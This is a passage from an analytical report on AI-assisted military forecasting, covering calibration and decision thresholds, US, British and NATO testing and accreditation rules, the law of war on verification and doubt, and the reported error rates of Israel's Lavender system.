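| 13 | 22% |
| 14 | 15% |

The division should carry 13. A tool that forecasts "about ten" is right about the typical month but would leave the division three short. In the first weeks of a war, the old probabilities may no longer hold. The division can still use the forecast if it holds a larger reserve, compares actual use with the forecast range every day, and orders more as soon as use goes above that range.

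A forecast of an enemy attack fails several of the criteria, but it can still be useful. If extra guards would prevent a loss 50 times what they cost, they are worth posting when the chance of an attack is above 2%. A tool that can only narrow the chance to between 5% and 20% is good enough for that decision, because the whole range is above this 2% threshold. That range is far too low to justify a first strike with a threshold of 80%, even before considering the harm to others or the enemy's response.

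The forecast also isn't good enough to justify sending the usual guards home. That would require confidence that the chance of an attack is below 2%, and it takes nearly a thousand scored forecasts to tell a 1% risk from a 2% one. Software that detects unfamiliar inputs won't help much if the enemy makes the day before an attack look ordinary. A sensible commander could therefore let the tool add guards to a fixed minimum but never go below it. Otherwise, an enemy who worked out that the commander sends guards home when the forecast is low would have a reason to produce a low forecast.

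## What do military rules and the law of war require of a forecast?

Military rules already require some of what a careful commander would want from a forecasting tool, such as that it be tested for its intended use. But most were written for simulations and weapons, and no US, British or NATO rule clearly requires a tool's probabilities to match how often the predicted events happen. The law of war, by contrast, regulates the people who decide on an attack, whatever software they use.

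### Accreditation for a stated use

The main US rule on models is *DoD Instruction 5000.61* (2024), from the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War. It requires three steps for the models, simulations and data that support the department's decisions. Verification checks the software against its developers' design, and validation checks it against the real world. Accreditation officially certifies that the model is acceptable for a specific use.

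The statement of use has to describe the kind of problem, how staff will apply the model and what kind of output it gives. A model accredited for comparing two supply plans is therefore not accredited for predicting next month's fuel shortage, even if the software is identical. Under a rule like this, the Patriot's tracking software would have needed a new review before it was used against Scuds instead of aircraft.

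The instruction also gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a model represents foreign forces accurately. The agency can probably confirm that a model has the right range for an enemy's tanks, but it would find it much harder to confirm that a simulated enemy general acts as a real one would.

This instruction makes estimates of uncertainty optional, as a supplement to the evidence from validation. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.102* (2024) is stricter. It requires every report on a model to quantify the model's uncertainty, and requires testers to decide at the start how much uncertainty is acceptable. Testers can't validate a model with the data that developers used to build or train it, and they must compare its predictions with later live tests, which is close to keeping a scored record of forecasts.

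The manual's position on extrapolation is similar to that of academic critics of AI prediction tools. Testers may sometimes use physical laws to extend results to conditions where they have no live data, if they quantify the uncertainty. Otherwise, missing data may prevent accreditation.

However, the manual applies only to models that replace live data in operational and live-fire tests of military systems. It doesn't cover a staff's forecasts of enemy action, such as whether the enemy will attack on Friday. Uncertainty estimates made under the manual can also be quite loose, because it allows rough educated guesses where real-world data are missing. A range based on such a guess may be the best available, but nobody knows how often such ranges contain the outcome.

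### What the AI testing rules add

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets rules for operational tests of AI systems. Its most useful requirement is an independent set of test data that developers never see and that includes cases unlike the training data. Testers must also plan for poisoned data, help detect changes in the incoming data after the system enters service, and study whether users notice when the system is operating outside the conditions it can handle.

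The manual asks for measures such as accuracy, precision and recall. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alarms that are true, and recall is the share of real cases that the system detects. None of them tests calibration. Suppose two tools raise the same alarms, and 60% of the alarms are true. One tool gives a 60% chance of an attack with each alarm and the other gives 99%. They score the same on all three measures, although the second would badly mislead a commander.

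CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, notes that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with how well it performs in operations.

The manual's larger gap is that it excludes generative AI, the class that includes language models, until suitable test procedures mature. This exclusion matters because a language model helped to rank targets in the Iran campaign. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI to later editions. According to the guidebook, comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because small changes in the input can change the output.

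The general rule on models may not close this gap. It defines a model as a representation of a system, entity, phenomenon or process. A statistical forecast of conflict deaths would fit that definition. A general-purpose language model fits less clearly, because nobody built it to represent a particular army. The guidebook warns that "model" means something different in machine learning than in simulation. A staff officer might therefore ask a chatbot for the odds of an attack without triggering any duty to accredit it.

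Here is what the three binding US documents require:

| What the rule covers | Calibrated probabilities | Stated uncertainty | Comparison with outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and simulations in general | Not required | Optional | Validation for the stated use |
| Models that replace live data in weapons tests | Not required by name | Required | Required, against later live tests |
| AI systems, except generative AI and some other advanced types | Not required | No general rule for forecasts | Tests on unseen data, then monitoring in service |

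ODNI requires human analysts to explain their uncertainty and use standard terms for likelihood, such as "likely". Its rules on wording are more detailed than those for a tool that displays a probability such as "73%".

These documents appear to remain in force. A September 2025 guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) lists the general instruction on models among the policies that apply to autonomous systems. The two manuals implement a broader testing instruction, 5000.98, which was still listed in the *Policies and Guides Change Log* of the DAU, the Pentagon's acquisition university, when last checked. The log then had entries from April 2026. The department also cites that instruction in a rule issued under its new name, the Department of War, so the manuals are probably still valid too. However, new orders in 2026 made it easier to set such rules aside.

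### Thirty days to field a new model

In a strategy dated 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) ordered its AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach troops within 30 days of their public release. The strategy requires future purchases to treat this deadline as a primary criterion. It also created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive non-statutory requirements, and it lists testing and certification among the possible "blockers".

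The board can waive only "non-statutory" requirements, so it can't waive an act of Congress, including the laws that require operational tests of major weapons. But the instruction and manuals described above are the department's own rules, so the board could presumably waive much of what they add to the law. It is unclear whether it has done so for any forecasting tool.

There are strong reasons to field new AI models quickly. Suppose a staff asks an AI tool 1,000 factual questions a month, and a new model would cut the error rate from 20% to 10%. Each month of delay would then mean 100 more wrong answers. Field use also produces evidence that a laboratory can't, and the strategy calls for feedback "within days not years" and updates faster than an enemy can adapt. Secretary of War Pete Hegseth said the department now treats barriers such as testing as operational risks, according to Air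 University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

That argument depends on knowing that the new model is better at the task, and thirty days is often too short to find out. If a tool makes one forecast a day about events a week ahead, only 23 forecasts will have come due by day 30. It takes about 85 independent forecasts to tell 90% coverage from 80%. When the next model arrives, its record starts at zero. A unit could run the old and new models side by side on the same questions and switch only once the new one had been shown to be better, but that would take discipline in a system that measures success by speed. The strategy calls for measures of deployment speed, usage and mission impact. It also orders benchmarks for "model objectivity", but it doesn't mention calibration.

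The second change came on 5 June, when President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It makes assurance one of four pillars of policy, alongside faster adoption, and requires AI systems to be reliable and robust. It defines reliability as the ability to perform "as required, without failure, under given conditions". This definition needs adapting for forecasts, because a tool that gives a 70% chance of an attack hasn't failed if no attack comes. An agency would have to define failure over many forecasts. For example, it could say that a tool fails if its 80% ranges contain fewer than 75% of outcomes.

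The memorandum gave the secretary of war until 3 September to update the directive on autonomy in weapons, and defence and intelligence officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI. Those methods could close the gap on language models, but it is unclear whether officials met either deadline or whether the methods cover calibration. The White House also asked for plans for an AI test range, if there is money for one.

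Kane and Chaudhry argue that the Pentagon was right to remove many old barriers but has not built the capacity to evaluate what it adopts. On 1 May it raised the number of AI vendors cleared for its most secret networks from one to eight, without adding test facilities, staff or legal expertise to match. It also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry worry that operators will stop using a tool if nobody has worked out how it fails, which would defeat the purpose of fielding it quickly.

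Some of their criticism of the June memorandum is overstated. The one-month deadline for new models that they attribute to it comes from the January strategy, and the memorandum's public text demands only rapid access in general terms. The memorandum also assigns the work on test methods and a joint assurance strategy to named officials, although they say it names no office responsible for assurance. It guarantees no money for either task.

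The shortage of testers is partly deliberate. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a reorganisation of the Pentagon's operational test office that cut its staff by roughly half. In *After DOT&E*, Jones (2025) describes the reorganisation's aims as more agility and less bureaucratic friction, and sees it as a chance to rethink how testing can support speed. Faster testing is possible in principle. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, recommended that the Pentagon involve testers in acquisition strategies and test in repeated rounds, with continual feedback from users. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, accepted five in part and rejected one.

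### British and NATO policy

Britain's main policy is JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers AI from planning to retirement and makes senior officers in each part of the ministry responsible for its ethical use. Like the American rules, it leaves each project to show that a system is dependable enough for its purpose. It sets no general accuracy figure and doesn't appear to require calibrated probabilities or a public record of forecasts. This flexibility makes sense for a policy that covers both drones and payroll software, but it means project teams must decide for themselves to ask for calibration.

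NATO's principle of reliability, which the allies adopted in 2021, says that AI applications will have explicit, well-defined use cases, and that NATO or its members will test their safety, security and robustness within those uses throughout each application's life cycle. It closely follows the wording of a principle that the Pentagon adopted in 2020. The NATO principle supports accrediting a tool for a stated use, but doesn't specify how accurate a forecast must be or how to report its uncertainty.

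A platform such as Maven is hard to fit into this scheme. Fusing radar tracks, choosing targets and forecasting an attack are different uses, and evidence that the platform is reliable for one is weak evidence that it is reliable for the others. If an army accredits "Maven" as a whole, the promise of well-defined uses loses most of its value.

### Verification, precautions and doubt

The law of war never mentions AI forecasts, but it does regulate decisions under uncertainty. Its most detailed rules are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty from 1977:

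- Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is a lawful military one.
- They must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise harm to civilians, for example by choosing a different weapon or time. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not a military one.
- If there is doubt about whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as a civilian.
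- They must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but many of its rules still bind them as customary law. The exact content of the rule on doubt is more contested. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its law of war manual to instruct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

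Verifying a target requires an estimate of present facts, such as who is in a building. The rule on excessive harm requires a projection of what an attack would do. Lawyers judge both on the information reasonably available at the time, so an unexpected death doesn't by itself prove that the decision was unlawful, and a reckless decision can still be unlawful even if it happens to turn out well.

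The treaty doesn't use "expected" to mean a mathematical average. Suppose one strike would almost certainly kill five civilians, while another has a 10% chance of killing 50 and otherwise kills nobody. Both average five deaths, but a commander who sees only "5" can't weigh the second risk properly, or see that a short delay to check the building might remove it. The law doesn't explicitly require a forecast to give a range, but a range would make it much easier for commanders to comply.

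The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to develop the law of war, set out its position in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a set of observations published with a study by Arthur Holland Michel. The ICRC accepts that decision-support systems can help commanders assess all the available information. But it says people must make the legal judgments, and relying on a single system's output to decide whether a target is lawful "is unlikely to satisfy this obligation". It urges particular caution with tools that recommend actions or make predictions, and wants users to have time to question an output and a separate source to check it against.

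One of its concerns is that a single system may now combine several judgments that different people used to make. Suppose a recommendation to strike depends on five independent judgments, each with a 95% chance of being right. The chance that all five are right is

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

An officer who sees only the final recommendation cannot tell which of the five is weakest. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of such decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

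The strike on the school in Minab shows why verification matters, but no published official finding establishes that AI caused it. The protocol requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that places such as schools are civilian. If press reports of outdated intelligence are right, the legal question is what checks were feasible before the strike, regardless of whether the old data came from a computer system or a paper file.

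### Does the law imply a number?

None of these rules sets a percentage. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule on doubt applies only if "substantial doubt" remains after a commander has assessed the available information. In the Galić case in 2003, the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the target was a combatant. Israel's Supreme Court held in 2006 that the army carries a heavy burden of proof before it attacks a civilian for taking part in hostilities, and must verify carefully if there is doubt. Different officers could take each of the words "substantial", "reasonable" and "heavy" to mean quite different probabilities.

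Some lawyers think a fixed threshold of certainty would be a mistake. Michael Schmitt and Michael Schauss argued in 2019 that the certainty an attacker needs depends on the circumstances, including the value of the target and the harm an error would do. A threshold low enough for a soldier under fire, who has seconds to decide, would be far too low for a staff that may have days to plan the bombing of a house.

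The argument for setting a numerical threshold is that software makes one hard to avoid. If a system scores people and flags everyone above 80, someone has chosen that cutoff. Recording the cutoff and its error rate would at least let a lawyer or a court examine the choice. The danger is that officers would treat meeting the threshold as permission. Under a 90% rule, an analyst with a 92% estimate might skip a phone call that would have shown the target was a teacher.

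The duty to verify rules out approving an attack just because a probability passes a threshold. If a feasible check could change the decision, the attacker has to make it, even if the probability already looks high. A threshold could still serve as a minimum below which nobody may propose an attack, as long as staff check each case above it. The law doesn't require such a minimum, but it seems compatible with one.

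### Lavender's 90%

The best-known figure in this debate comes from an April 2024 report on Israel's war in Gaza by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call. He described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had checked a random sample of several hundred people marked by Lavender, found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas in 90% of cases, and then approved its widespread use. At one point, Lavender had reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people.

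By the US manual's definitions, this figure is precision rather than accuracy, because the checkers looked only at people the system had marked. That makes it more relevant than the 90% in the earlier example of a base alarm, where most alarms were false. It still means one marked person in ten was wrongly identified. If the sample had 300 people, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 14%, or about 2,600 to 5,200 wrongly identified people on a list of 37,000.

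Even this range is valid only if the sample resembled the whole list. Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative, and that this threshold changed. Suppose the first 10,000 names are 95% correct, and the army then lowers the threshold and adds 10,000 names that are 70% correct. The precision of the full list falls to 82.5%, but people may keep quoting 95%.

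An average also can't settle whether there is doubt about a particular person. If the system is always right about 80% of the people it marks and no better than a coin toss about the rest, its overall precision is

0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%

The rule on doubt would clearly protect someone in the second group, but the 90% doesn't show who belongs to it.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Affiliation with Hamas is not enough to make someone a lawful target, because Hamas also governed Gaza and employed civilians. Abraham's sources said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, militants' relatives, and people who had a militant's old phone. If the checkers relied on the same phone data as the software, they may have repeated some of its mistakes.

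The figure also leaves out everyone else in the building. According to the same report, the army estimated how many people were in a house partly from the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people was counted as holding five. But families tend to leave together, so the real number would often be ten or zero. The target's presence at home was some evidence that the family had stayed, which made ten more likely. A system could therefore identify every militant correctly and still badly underestimate the civilian deaths from each strike.

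The Israeli military rejected this account. It said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people it may attack, and said analysts must independently check that each target meets the legal definition.

If the military's description is right, the 90% applies to an early stage, and the error rate among the people it attacked depends on how well analysts checked the names. If 1,000 people are marked, 100 of them wrongly, and analysts catch 90 of the mistakes while keeping every correct name, about 1% of the approved targets are wrong. If they catch only ten, about 9% are wrong. The military has not published results that would show which case is closer to what happened.
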